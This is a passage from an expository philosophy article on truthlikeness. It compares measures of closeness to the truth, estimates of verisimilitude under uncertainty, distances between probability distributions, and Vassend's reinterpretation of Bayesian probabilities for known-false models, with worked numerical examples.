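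The encyclopedia criticises min-sum for putting "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry". But the encyclopedia uses unscaled distances, which give the sum much more influence. With scaled distances, this happens only if the sum has more than twice the weight of the minimum. Kuipers objects instead that the formula adds a distance to a ratio of distances, so a complete answer's score is not simply its distance from the truth. "Cold, dry and still" is at the maximum distance, 1, but scores only 0.75. One of Kuipers's own measures, on which higher scores are better, divides average closeness by the number of possibilities left open. But it gives "cold, dry and windy", which has two errors, a score of 0.33 and the true statement "hot" only 0.17.

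### Must a stronger truth be closer?

The main dispute over the average and min-sum measures is whether a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, argues that it must be, because scientists who move from a true theory to a stronger true theory have made progress. He rejects Oddie's average measure for this reason.

The encyclopedia's reply uses the number of planets, which is eight. The false answers "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20" and so on, up to "exactly 20", get stronger but intuitively less truthlike. Adding "or 8" to each answer makes it true, and the answers still get stronger along the series. The argument is that it would be odd if this small addition made the answers get more truthlike along the series when the original ones get less so, especially since adding "or 9" instead seems to leave them getting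 less truthlike. So some stronger truths must be further from the whole truth.

This is a reasonable objection to Niiniluoto's principle, but it supports averaging less than it seems to. The average distance of "8, or between 10 and 20" is 6.4. It rises as the range shrinks, reaching 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", but then falls to 6 for "8 or 20". Adding "or 9" gives the same pattern, with a rise from 6.5 to 8.6 and a fall back to 6.5. So the average doesn't fully fit the intuition behind the example either.

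Part of the disagreement is about method. Tichý trusted judgements about particular cases, whereas Popper's followers trust general principles. Niiniluoto wants to adjust each in light of the other, and has listed thirteen conditions that a good measure should meet. By his count min-sum does best on them, but he chose the conditions himself. Some critics conclude that there is no objective way to choose between the measures. Any of them works for the next step.

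### Estimating closeness when the truth is unknown

All the scores so far assume that we know the truth. To estimate a statement's closeness without knowing it, Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that we work out how close the statement would be if each complete answer in turn were true, and then average the results, giving more weight to the answers we find more credible:

$$ETL(A \mid e) = P(C_1 \mid e)\,TL(A, C_1) + \dots + P(C_n \mid e)\,TL(A, C_n)$$

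Here $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the complete answers, $TL(A, C_i)$ is the truthlikeness A would have if $C_i$ were true, and $P(C_i \mid e)$ is the credence in $C_i$ given the evidence *e*. The result is A's expected truthlikeness. Niiniluoto reserves the word "verisimilitude" for this estimate. Distance can replace truthlikeness throughout, in which case a smaller number is better.

Suppose a forecaster considers only temperature and rain, and has credence 0.5 in hot and rainy, 0.2 in hot and dry, 0.2 in cold and rainy, and 0.1 in cold and dry. The middle columns give each statement's average distance from each possible truth.

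| Statement | If hot, rainy (0.5) | If hot, dry (0.2) | If cold, rainy (0.2) | If cold, dry (0.1) | Probability | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot and rainy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| hot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| tautology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The expected distance of "hot and rainy" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6. "Hot" also allows hot and dry weather. If the weather is hot, one of these two possibilities is right and the other is off by one, for an average distance of 0.5. If the weather is cold, one is off by one and the other by two, for an average of 1.5. The expected distance of "hot" is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.8. The tautology is at distance 1 whatever the weather.

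Ranking the three hypotheses by expected closeness reverses their ranking by probability. The tautology is certain to be true but has the largest expected distance, while "hot and rainy" has an even chance of being true and the smallest expected distance. The forecaster's credences favour hot over cold and rain over dry, so even if "hot and rainy" is false, it is probably wrong about only one feature.

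The reversal depends partly on the average measure. On that measure, the expected distance of an incomplete answer is simply the mean of the expected distances of the complete answers it leaves open. "Hot and rainy" has an expected distance of 0.6 and "hot and dry" 1.0, so "hot" has 0.8. An incomplete answer can therefore never beat the best complete one, however weak the evidence. Min-sum, with the same weights as before, gives 0.25 for "hot and rainy", 0.23 for "hot" and 0.33 for the tautology. The more cautious answer now comes out slightly ahead of the complete one, so two people with the same credences can disagree about which answer is probably closer to the truth. (Whether either of them should go on to accept that answer is a separate issue.)

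Even among complete answers, the most probable need not have the smallest expected distance. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 that a committee has one member, 0.3 that it has nine and 0.3 that it has ten. "One" is the most probable answer, but its expected distance is 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.1, while that of "nine" is 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.5. The credence in "ten" counts in favour of "nine", because nine would be nearly right if there were ten members. For the same reason, an answer with zero probability, such as a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted, can still have a small expected distance.

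### Convergence to actual truthlikeness

An estimate based on bad credences will be bad, but more evidence may eventually correct it. For generalisations, whether it does depends on how the inquirer distributes credence at the start.

In the mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap recommended giving equal initial probability to every statement of how many individuals there are of each kind, which makes it possible to learn from experience. If swans are either white or not, and the first *n* are all white, the probability that the next is white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 0.99 after a hundred white swans. But the probability that the next *m* are all white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is only about 0.5 for the next hundred and shrinks towards zero as *m* increases. So in an infinite universe, "all swans are white" has probability zero however many white swans we have seen. As the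 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this holds for every genuine universal generalisation, and conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero.

Jaakko Hintikka solved this problem in the 1960s by assigning the initial probabilities to constituents. In the swan example there are three: only white swans exist, only non-white swans exist, or both kinds do. Suppose each gets 1/3, and that we use Carnap's rule for predictions if both kinds exist. Observing *n* white swans rules out "only non-white". This evidence has probability 1 if only white swans exist and 1/(*n* + 1) if both kinds do. The probability of "only white" is therefore now (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten swans and approaches 1 as *n* grows.

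We can calculate how the expected distances change as the evidence comes in. "Only white" is at distance 1/2 from "both kinds", because they differ on one of the two kinds, and at distance 1 from "only non-white", because they differ on both.

| Evidence | Expected distance of "only white" | Expected distance of "both kinds" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ten white swans | 0.04 | 0.46 |
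| ten white swans and a black one | 0.50 | 0 |

Both white and black swans exist, so the actual distances are 0.5 and 0. The estimates are badly wrong after ten white swans, but observing a black swan corrects them at once.

The general result works in the same way. The constituent that contains exactly the kinds observed so far changes only when a new kind turns up, and because there are finitely many kinds, this eventually stops happening. From then on, the probability of this constituent approaches 1, and the expected truthlikeness of any statement A in the language approaches the truthlikeness A would have if the constituent were true. If every existing kind has been observed by then, the constituent is true, so expected truthlikeness approaches actual truthlikeness. If black swans exist but never appear in the sample, the estimates approach the wrong values, and the inquirer becomes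 increasingly confident in them.

In *Approaching probabilistic and deterministic nomic truths in an inductive probabilistic way*, Kuipers (2021) shows that every kind will turn up with probability 1 in one sort of case. This is a series of independent trials with finitely many observable outcomes, where the chance of each outcome stays the same, as when someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back. The target is the set of outcomes that are really possible, and each of these will eventually occur, with probability 1, because it has a positive chance on every trial. Kuipers proves that a hypothesis's estimated distance from the truth then converges to its actual distance with probability 1. So if one hypothesis is closer to the truth than another, its estimated distance will also be smaller in the long run.

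This result is solid but narrow. Philosophers have worked out the version based on Hintikka's system only for languages whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, such as "white". Most scientific theories also need relations, such as "attracts" or "is heavier than". Kuipers's proof requires observable outcomes, and he doesn't claim that it extends to theoretical ones. Realists, however, mainly want to know whether theories of things like electrons are getting closer to the truth. Both results are about the long run, so they don't limit how wrong an estimate may be after ten observations or ten thousand.

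### Laudan's complaint

The philosopher Larry Laudan was among the sceptics who thought truthlikeness was useless whether or not we can find out the truth. According to Niiniluoto, Laudan dismissed talk of verisimilitude as "so much mumbo jumbo".

The convergence results don't fully answer this complaint. They guarantee accurate estimates only in the limit, where the inquirer is also almost certain of the whole truth (as far as the language can express it). Laudan could say that nobody needs the estimates by then. If the estimates are useful at all, they are useful earlier, while several complete answers are still credible.

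At that stage, collecting truths is not a reliable way to recognise progress without estimating it. On min-sum, adding a truth that a true theory doesn't already imply always brings the theory closer to the whole truth. The average measure gives no such guarantee, even for basic truths such as "it will rain". Suppose a theory leaves open the truth ("hot, rainy and windy"), "hot, dry and windy" and "cold, rainy and still", for an average distance of 1. Adding "it will rain" rules out the dry possibility, but the average distance of the other two is still 1. Min-sum's guarantee applies only to true theories, and scientists rarely know that their theories are true. Adding truths can move a false theory further from the truth, as it did for the inquirer who believed there were either 7 or 100 planets.

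The better reply is that we can estimate truthlikeness, just as we can estimate a coin's bias. The forecaster above doesn't know tomorrow's weather, but can still work out that "hot and rainy" has an expected distance of 0.6 and the tautology 1.0. Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress, an increase in actual truthlikeness, from estimated progress, an increase in expected truthlikeness on the evidence. A forecaster who moves from the tautology to "hot and rainy" makes estimated progress. If the weather turns out cold and dry, the move increased the distance from the truth from 1 to 2, but it was still reasonable on the evidence.

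Some critics object that such estimates aren't objective because they change with the evidence. Niiniluoto grants that they change, but replies that a fallibilist must also treat any claim to have found the truth as open to revision. If it can be reasonable to believe on good evidence that a theory is true, and later discover that we were wrong, it can be just as reasonable to believe that a theory is close to the truth and later revise that belief.

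Thomas Kuhn raised a related doubt when he asked whether it helps to imagine one full, objective account of nature as the goal of science. If the goal is infinitely complex, every theory might seem infinitely far from it. Niiniluoto answers that to compare two theories, we need only the complete truth that can be stated in a language rich enough to express both.

So Laudan was wrong to infer that we can't estimate closeness to the truth without knowing the truth. His complaint is stronger as a practical objection. The formula requires a list of complete answers, a distance between each pair and a credence in each answer. The forecaster has all of these, but a physicist comparing two theories of the electron usually doesn't. Without them, we can use the formula to say what it would mean to estimate which theory is closer to the truth, but not to calculate the estimate.

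## When the truth is itself a probability distribution

So far the truth has been a particular fact, such as tomorrow's weather, or a general one, such as which kinds of swan exist. But the truth can also be a chance, such as a bent coin's chance of landing heads on each toss or a radioactive atom's chance of decaying within an hour. A chance is a tendency of the coin or the atom itself, which shows up as a stable frequency over a long series of trials. It is not anybody's credence, and it can differ from the frequency in a short series, since a fair coin often lands heads six times in ten. Niiniluoto points out that statisticians can still assign chances to coins even if the laws of mechanics determine every toss in advance.

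An exact hypothesis about a chance is almost sure to be false. The chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and an inquirer who spreads credence smoothly over that range gives each exact value zero credence. If the true chance is 0.6, the hypotheses "0.59" and "0.02" both keep zero credence however often we toss the coin, though 0.59 is much closer to the truth. They don't differ in how much content they have either, because, as Kuipers notes, exact hypotheses exclude one another and are equally strong. The inquirer can have a positive credence in a range, such as "between 0.58 and 0.62", but that amounts to a credence that the chance is close to 0.6.

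Counting a theory's correct claims is also a poor way to measure how close it is to the truth. Suppose a football team's chances of winning, drawing and losing are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A theory that puts them at 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 gets one of the three exactly right. A theory that puts them at 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19 gets none exactly right, but it is obviously closer overall.

How close a theory is to the truth can also change when the target is a chance. If the question is which kinds of bird exist, "all swans are white" is wrong about black swans. Niiniluoto considers instead a target that is the chance that a swan is white, which is about 0.95. The claim that this chance is 1 is then closer to the truth than the claim that it is 0.5, even though only the second claim allows for black swans.

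### City-block, Euclidean and Kullback–Leibler distance

Mathematicians have proposed many measures of the distance between two probability distributions, and Niiniluoto cites a survey that lists 45. Let $t_1, \dots, t_k$ be the true chances of the possible outcomes and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the chances according to a theory. Three common measures are

$$d_1(x,t) = \sum_i |x_i - t_i|, \qquad d_2(x,t) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - t_i)^2}, \qquad D(t \,\|\, x) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{x_i}.$$

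City-block distance adds up the errors. Euclidean distance squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of each true chance to the theory's figure, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the true chances. Rosenkrantz (1980), in *Measuring truthlikeness*, first linked this divergence to truthlikeness by counting one statistical hypothesis as more truthlike than another if its divergence from the truth is smaller. Niiniluoto adopted the proposal in his 1987 book. Cevolani and Festa's measure, which averages differences in probability feature by feature, is closer to city-block distance.

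These measures can rank theories differently even in a simple case. Suppose a machine part has a 0.1 chance of failing within a year. One theory puts the chance at 0.01 and another at 0.25.

| Theory's chances (failing, lasting) | City-block | Euclidean | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.144 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.072 |

The 1 per cent theory is nearer the truth than the 25 per cent theory by city-block and Euclidean distance, but its divergence is about twice as large. With natural logarithms, its divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.99), or 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144. The large positive term comes from failures, whose probability the theory understates by a factor of ten. The 25 per cent theory overstates that probability by a factor of only two and a half.

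City-block distance measures the size of an error in probability, regardless of whether the true chance is large or small. Half the city-block distance is the largest error a theory makes about the probability of any event. This error matters to a manager who needs spares for 1,000 machines. About 100 parts will fail, so the 1 per cent theory leaves the manager about 90 parts short, while the 25 per cent theory leaves about 150 too many.

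The divergence depends on the ratios between the true probabilities and the theory's, and it is especially large when a theory gives a very low probability to something that happens. It is closely related to how well the theory fits the data. For example, if 10 parts out of 100 fail, this result is about 1,300 times as probable on the 25 per cent theory as on the 1 per cent theory.

When there are only two outcomes, Euclidean and city-block distance always rank theories the same way, because the two errors are the same size. With three outcomes the rankings can differ, since squaring gives extra weight to large errors. If the true chances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a theory with 0.55, 0.15 and 0.3 has a city-block distance of 0.30 and a Euclidean distance of 0.21. A theory with 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 has a larger city-block distance, 0.32, but a smaller Euclidean distance, 0.20, because its error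 is spread more evenly.

Unlike the other two measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. If we swap the theory and the truth in the formula, so that we weight by the theory's chances instead of the true ones, the 1 per cent theory scores 0.071 and the 25 per cent theory 0.092, which reverses the ranking again. Weighting by the true chances seems right if we want to know how well a theory will do in the actual world, but this is an extra choice that the symmetric measures don't require.

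Niiniluoto concludes from his own examples that the various measures give fairly similar comparisons. He finds differences and squared differences simple and useful for particular probability values, and the divergence convenient for whole distributions. But the machine part has only two outcomes, so its chance of failure fixes the whole distribution. Both recommendations therefore apply, and the measures they favour rank the theories in opposite orders.

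### Zero chances and near misses

The divergence also becomes infinite when a theory assigns zero probability to a possible outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The theory that it always lands heads is nearly right, but its divergence from the truth is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. The theory that the coin is fair has a divergence of only 0.64. Rosenkrantz suggested replacing the zero with a small chance that somebody has misclassified the outcome. Niiniluoto finds this ad hoc and recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such cases. It measures how far the theory and the truth each diverge from the distribution halfway between them, then averages the two results. It is never infinite, and it gives "always heads" a score of 0.003 and the fair-coin theory 0.19.

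But even this repair misses something. In 1990 the astronomer William Jefferys imagined three pundits forecasting a stock-market index. The first names a value with a narrow margin of error, the second names the same value with a much wider margin, and the third says only that the market will fluctuate. Jefferys thought the narrow forecast would impress us most if the index came out even close to it, and that we might want to look into how the pundit did it.

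Suppose the narrow forecast spreads its probability evenly between 98 and 102, and the wide forecast between 80 and 120. The true chances are spread evenly between 102.5 and 104.5. Any value the index could take would refute the narrow forecast. If these two forecasts were the only candidates, conditionalization would move all credence to the wide one. Yet the narrow forecast was only a few points out, while the wide one made 81 as likely as 103.

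| Measure | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| City-block | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Average shift needed | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The first three measures favour the wide forecast. They compare the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome and ignore how far apart the outcomes are. The narrow forecast doesn't overlap with the truth, so its city-block and Jensen–Shannon scores are the worst possible, and a forecast of "between 1 and 5" would score the same. Niiniluoto calls such measures vertical, because on a graph they depend only on the heights of the two curves.

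He suggests adding a horizontal element by measuring how far we would have to move a theory's probability to turn it into the true distribution. Statisticians call this the earth mover's distance. The last row of the table gives it for the two forecasts, in points on the index. On this measure the narrow forecast is much closer to the truth, as Jefferys's example suggests it should be.

One of Niiniluoto's examples has three outcomes in a row, which we can think of as a bird laying one, two or three eggs, each with a true chance of 1/3. He sets the distance between neighbouring outcomes at 1/2. One theory gives the outcomes chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both theories are at a city-block distance of 2/3 from the true chances. But correcting the theory that favours two eggs means moving 1/6 of the probability one step in each direction, which totals 1/6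 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. Correcting the theory that favours three eggs means moving 1/6 by one step and another 1/6 by two steps, which totals 1/4.

Niiniluoto leaves the full development of this idea for later work, but his treatment of radioactive decay already has the same effect. A law of decay gives the chance that an atom will have decayed by each moment. He measures the distance between two laws by the area between their curves, which equals the difference between the average lifetimes they predict. If atoms last 10 years on average, a law that predicts 12 years is at distance 2 from the true law.

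"The market will fluctuate" raises a different difficulty because it is an incomplete answer. It rules out a constant index but doesn't specify the chances of anything else, so infinitely many distributions are compatible with it. We could average their distances from the truth, as Tichý and Oddie do with possibilities, but the average would depend on how we weight the distributions. We could also choose a finite list of candidates beforehand, but then the score would depend on the list. Kuipers considers only complete answers and leaves this problem open.

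### Learning a chance from experience

An inquirer who doesn't know the true chances can't calculate any of these distances, but can estimate them by averaging over the possible truths. Niiniluoto does this for a coin. The inquirer starts with credence spread evenly over all possible chances of heads, and the coin then lands heads six times in ten tosses. The expected divergence is 0.040 for the hypothesis that the chance is 0.6, 0.054 for 0.5 and 0.070 for 0.7. All three hypotheses still have a credence of zero, so credence doesn't distinguish them. The expected divergence is smallest for 7/12, or about 0.583, which is the average of the possible chances weighted by the inquirer's credences after the tosses.

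Carnap's prediction rule gives the same number. In the form Kuipers uses, the probability that the next trial will have outcome $Q_i$ is a weighted mean of the frequency observed so far and an initial probability:

$$p(Q_i \mid e_n) = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{k} = \frac{n_i + \lambda/k}{n+\lambda}$$

Here $e_n$ is the record of the first $n$ trials, $n_i$ is the number of times $Q_i$ has occurred, and $k$ is the number of possible outcomes, which all start with probability $1/k$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more slowly the inquirer learns, as if they had also seen $\lambda$ imaginary trials divided equally among the outcomes. With six heads in ten tosses and $\lambda$ = 2, the probability of heads on the next toss is 10/12 × 0.6 + 2/12 × 0.5 = 7/12, or about 0.583. With $\lambda$ = 20 it is about 0.533. The rule that gave $(n + 1)/(n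 + 2)$ for white swans is the case with two outcomes and $\lambda$ = 2.

If $\lambda$ were 0, the prediction would be the observed frequency. Kuipers objects that this gives a probability of zero to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred. Someone who had seen a coin land heads once would be certain it would land heads again.

For any positive $\lambda$, Carnap's predictions converge to the true chance with probability 1. The observed frequency does so by the strong law of large numbers, and the weight of the initial probability shrinks towards zero. This gives the inquirer a way to approach a true distribution without ever settling on one hypothesis about it. (Kuipers shows that the result also holds if the inquirer starts from Hintikka's probabilities instead.)

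The predictions don't improve at every step. With a fair coin, the initial prediction of 1/2 is exactly right, and the first toss (with $\lambda$ = 2) moves it to 2/3 or 1/3. This contradicts Kuipers's claim that the expected distance from the true chance shrinks with every trial, or stays at zero if the true chance is 1/k. The proof is actually about the average prediction, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the true chance of heads is 0.75, the average prediction rises steadily from 0.5 at the start to 0.708 after ten tosses and 0.745 after a hundred, though the predictions in any single series of tosses will be more erratic.

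Convergence is also no help in choosing $\lambda$, since every positive value leads to the truth eventually. For short series the choice matters a great deal. Roberto Festa took up this problem in *Optimum inductive methods* (1993), which argues that an inquirer's initial probabilities should depend on background knowledge and on the goal of the inquiry, which Festa assumes to be a high degree of verisimilitude. According to Kuipers, part of this work generalises a result of Carnap's about which settings would be best if we knew the true chances. For a coin whose chance of heads is *t*, the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the expected squared error is

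$$\lambda = \frac{t(1-t)}{(t-\tfrac{1}{2})^2},$$

however many times we toss it. This is 24 if *t* is 0.6 and about 0.56 if *t* is 0.9. After ten tosses of the 0.6 coin, the expected squared error is 0.024 for someone who relies on the observed frequency alone, 0.017 with $\lambda$ = 2 and 0.007 with $\lambda$ = 24.

We can't apply the formula directly because it requires the chance we want to find, but background knowledge can partly make up for not knowing it. Ordinary coins are nearly fair, so a short run of heads should change our estimate only a little. A drawing pin could easily have a strong tendency to land point up, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes more sense than for a coin.

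### Closeness and fit with the data

Realists want to know whether a theory that is closer to the truth will also do better in tests. Kuipers proves a success theorem for two fixed theories about the chance of an outcome. One theory is closer to the true chance than the other if and only if we should expect it to be closer to the observed frequency.

The proof uses squared distances. If the true chance is *t*, a theory says *x*, and $f$ is the observed frequency in $n$ trials, then the expected squared distance between theory and data is

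$$E\left[(f-x)^2\right] = \frac{t(1-t)}{n} + (t-x)^2.$$

The first term is random variation in the data, which is the same for every theory, and the second is the theory's squared distance from the truth. (Kuipers's proof leaves out the division by $n$, but the omission doesn't affect the comparison.) Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6 and two theories put it at 0.55 and 0.75. For ten tosses, the expected squared distance is 0.024 + 0.0025 = 0.0265 for the first theory and 0.024 + 0.0225 = 0.0465 for the second.

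Success theorems usually show only that closeness to the truth leads to success, but this one also shows the converse. It concerns expected success, however, so a single series of tosses can mislead us. In ten tosses, the theory that gives heads a probability of 0.75 fits better whenever the coin lands heads at least seven times, which happens 38 per cent of the time. It fits better about 13 per cent of the time in a hundred tosses, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time in a thousand.

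Kuipers states the theorem for one outcome at a time, and extends it to whole distributions when one theory is at least as close as the other on every outcome. The same calculation works for Euclidean distance, because we can add up the squared errors. But there is a matching result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by which we should expect the data to have a higher log probability on the theory with the smaller divergence. In the example of the machine part, when 10 parts out of 100 fail, the 1 per cent theory is closer to the observed frequency, but the data are far more probable on the 25 per cent theory. Each distance has its own standard of success, so we can't use success in tests to choose between them.

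These theorems, like Kuipers's convergence result for estimated distances, assume independent trials, fixed chances and observable outcomes. Coin tosses meet these conditions well enough. Daily weather isn't independent from one day to the next, because rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, and a machine part that wears out has no fixed chance of failure.

*Probabilistic Truth Approximation and Fixed Points* (2021) describes a kind of approach to the truth that is sometimes possible when events are dependent, and contrasts it with the familiar case of independent trials. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 after a rainy day and 0.3 after a dry one. Starting from a rainy day, the chance of rain on the following days is 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on. Starting from a dry day, it is 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on. Both series approach 0.6, the only value that stays the same from one day to the next.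 The paper calls this "fading origins" and distinguishes it from the "washing out of the prior", in which accumulating evidence reduces the influence of an inquirer's initial credences. In the weather example, the influence of the first day fades even if nobody gathers any evidence.

### The chance of a single event

Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two kinds of chance. Statistical chance applies to a repeatable type of event, as when a meteorologist says that it rains on 30 per cent of days in a city. Single-case chance applies to a particular event, such as a 75 per cent chance of rain there tomorrow. Following Wesley Salmon, Schurz defines the single-case chance of rain tomorrow as the statistical chance of rain on days preceded by all the same relevant circumstances. If the world is deterministic, those circumstances determine whether it will rain, and every single-case chance is 0 or 1.

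When the true chance is available for comparison, Schurz scores both kinds of claim in the same way, on a scale from −1 for a claim that is as wrong as possible to 1 for one that is exactly correct. An error of 1/3 scores 0, because that is the average distance between two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. A claim that is off by 0.1 scores 0.7. For theories that make many claims, Schurz combines these scores with the relevant-consequence account.

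The two kinds differ in how we can judge a claim by evidence. We can check a statistical claim against frequencies in a sample, though a sample only makes the claim more or less probable. For rain tomorrow, we usually don't know which circumstances make a difference, so we don't know which days to count and can only wait to see whether it rains. Schurz therefore scores the forecast by its squared difference from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it doesn't. If he used the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who thought rain 75 per cent likely would expect to do best by announcing that it was certain.

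Schurz then rescales the result so that a forecast of 0.5 scores zero, which brings back part of the problem. The rescaling multiplies errors smaller than 0.5 by a larger factor than errors above it, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.84 if it rains and −0.52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80 per cent likely therefore expects a score of 0.57 from forecasting 0.8, but 0.62 from forecasting 0.92. Without the rescaling, the squared difference doesn't reward this exaggeration.

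Schurz also offers a method for combining the forecasts of several forecasters who disagree about which circumstances matter. It takes a weighted average, giving a forecaster more weight the further their past score exceeds the combination's, and no weight if their score is lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combination's average score after *n* forecasts by *m* forecasters is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$ below that of the best forecaster. With four forecasters and 400 forecasts, the gap is at most 0.1. This holds even if the best forecaster keeps changing, and it does not assume that the future will resemble the past. But the combination is guaranteed only to do about as well in the long run as the best forecaster available, so it may do poorly if they all do.

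## Credence that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth

Statisticians often have to compare hypotheses that they know are all false. Meteorologists, for example, estimate the strongest winds in a tropical storm from its lowest air pressure by fitting the formula

$$Y = \alpha(1010 - X)^n + \varepsilon,$$

where X is the pressure, Y is the wind speed and ε is random error. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so no values of α and *n* make it exactly true. A Bayesian statistician will still spread probability over the possible values and update it as measurements come in.

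If a probability is a credence that a hypothesis is true, and we know that every hypothesis we are considering is false, the axioms of probability require us to give each one probability zero. Conditionalization could then never raise any of these probabilities, so the inquiry could not get started. Olav Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem.

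A statistical model can contain a false assumption without raising this problem. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, Vassend (2016) gives the example of weighing an object on a scale. We might wrongly assume that the scale's errors follow a bell curve, but the object still has a mass, so "it weighs 2 kg" can be true. By contrast, if we fit a straight line to a curved relationship, no value we give for the slope can be true, because the relationship has no single slope.

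Odds of 5 to 1 on one false model against another are just as hard to interpret as probabilities, though some statisticians recommend giving models odds instead. We also can't easily read a model's probability as a credence that the model is approximately true, because Bayes's theorem requires alternatives that exclude one another, and two different hypotheses can both be approximately true. For example, if a coin's chance of heads (its bias) is 0.6, and any hypothesis within 0.2 of the truth counts as approximately true, then the hypotheses that the bias is 0.5 and that it is 0.75 are both approximately true.

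### Two readings of the probability

Vassend's solution is to read the probability of a hypothesis as the credence that it is the closest to the truth among those considered. Usually exactly one hypothesis on the list is the closest, so these credences can add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false. Jan Sprenger instead proposed reading the probability as conditional on the false supposition that one of the hypotheses is true. Similarly, we can be sure that nobody will ever toss a coin locked in a cabinet and still think it would have an even chance of landing heads if somebody did.

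Vassend denies that the first reading amounts to an ordinary credence in the proposition "0.5 is the nearest candidate", because Bayes's theorem requires a likelihood, the probability of the data given the hypothesis. "The bias is 0.5" gives six heads in ten tosses a probability of 0.205, but "0.5 is the nearest candidate" gives it no definite probability, since the true bias could be any value nearer to 0.5 than to the other candidates. Vassend therefore treats nearness as part of the attitude we take to the hypothesis, without changing the hypothesis or its likelihood.

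We can test this on Niiniluoto's coin, which landed heads six times in ten after we had spread our credence evenly over all possible biases. There we can calculate the credence in nearness directly. If the candidates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then

$$P(0.5 \text{ is nearest}) = \int_{0.375}^{0.625} 2310\,p^6(1-p)^4\,dp \approx 0.53,$$

since 0.5 is the nearest candidate whenever the true bias lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The alternative is to give the three exact hypotheses equal probabilities at the start, as if one of them had to be true, and update in the ordinary way.

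| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is nearest:** initial credence | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Probability of six heads in ten | 0.017 | 0.193 | 0.097 |
| Credence after the tosses | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| **Candidate is exactly right:** initial credence | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of six heads in ten | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.146 |
| Credence after the tosses | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

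The results differ for two reasons. First, the outer candidates are nearest to a wider range of biases than 0.5 is, so they start with more credence. Second, "0.75 is nearest" covers biases close to 1, which make six heads in ten very unlikely, so it predicts the data less well than "the bias is 0.75". For 0.75, these two differences happen to cancel out. If we had changed only the initial credences, to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, ordinary updating would have given 0.05, 0.46 and 0.49, with the highest credence on 0.75.

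With more data, the two calculations give very different results. Suppose the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Ordinary updating now favours 0.5 over 0.75 by more than 500 trillion to one. But the credence that 0.5 is the nearest candidate is only about 0.95, because a true bias just above 0.625 would also fit the data fairly well. Someone who used the ordinary result to bet on the nearest candidate would offer far too generous odds on a claim that has about a one in twenty chance of being false.

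This is a serious difficulty for Vassend's reading. The reading gives prior probabilities a sensible meaning, but if we update them with each hypothesis's own likelihood, they soon stop being reasonable credences about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Vassend does say that the usual arguments for conditionalization depend on the standard reading of probability, and that the new readings may require a different updating rule.

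### Are the two readings equivalent?

Vassend argues that his solution and Sprenger's are equivalent. Sprenger doesn't explain how to work out what would be probable if one of the false hypotheses were true, so Vassend borrows David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. According to Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true, roughly, if B is true in the possible world most similar to ours among those in which A is true. This requires a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, just as Vassend's reading requires a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth.

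We can use a ranking of worlds by their similarity to the actual world to rank hypotheses by their closeness to the truth, and vice versa. We rank a hypothesis by the most similar world in which it is true, and a world by the hypothesis closest to the truth among those true in it. A hypothesis is then the closest to the truth if and only if it is true in the most similar world in which one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin's bias is really 0.6 and the hypotheses are that it is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the most similar world in which one of them is true is one in which the bias is 0.5, so that hypothesis is the closest to the truth.

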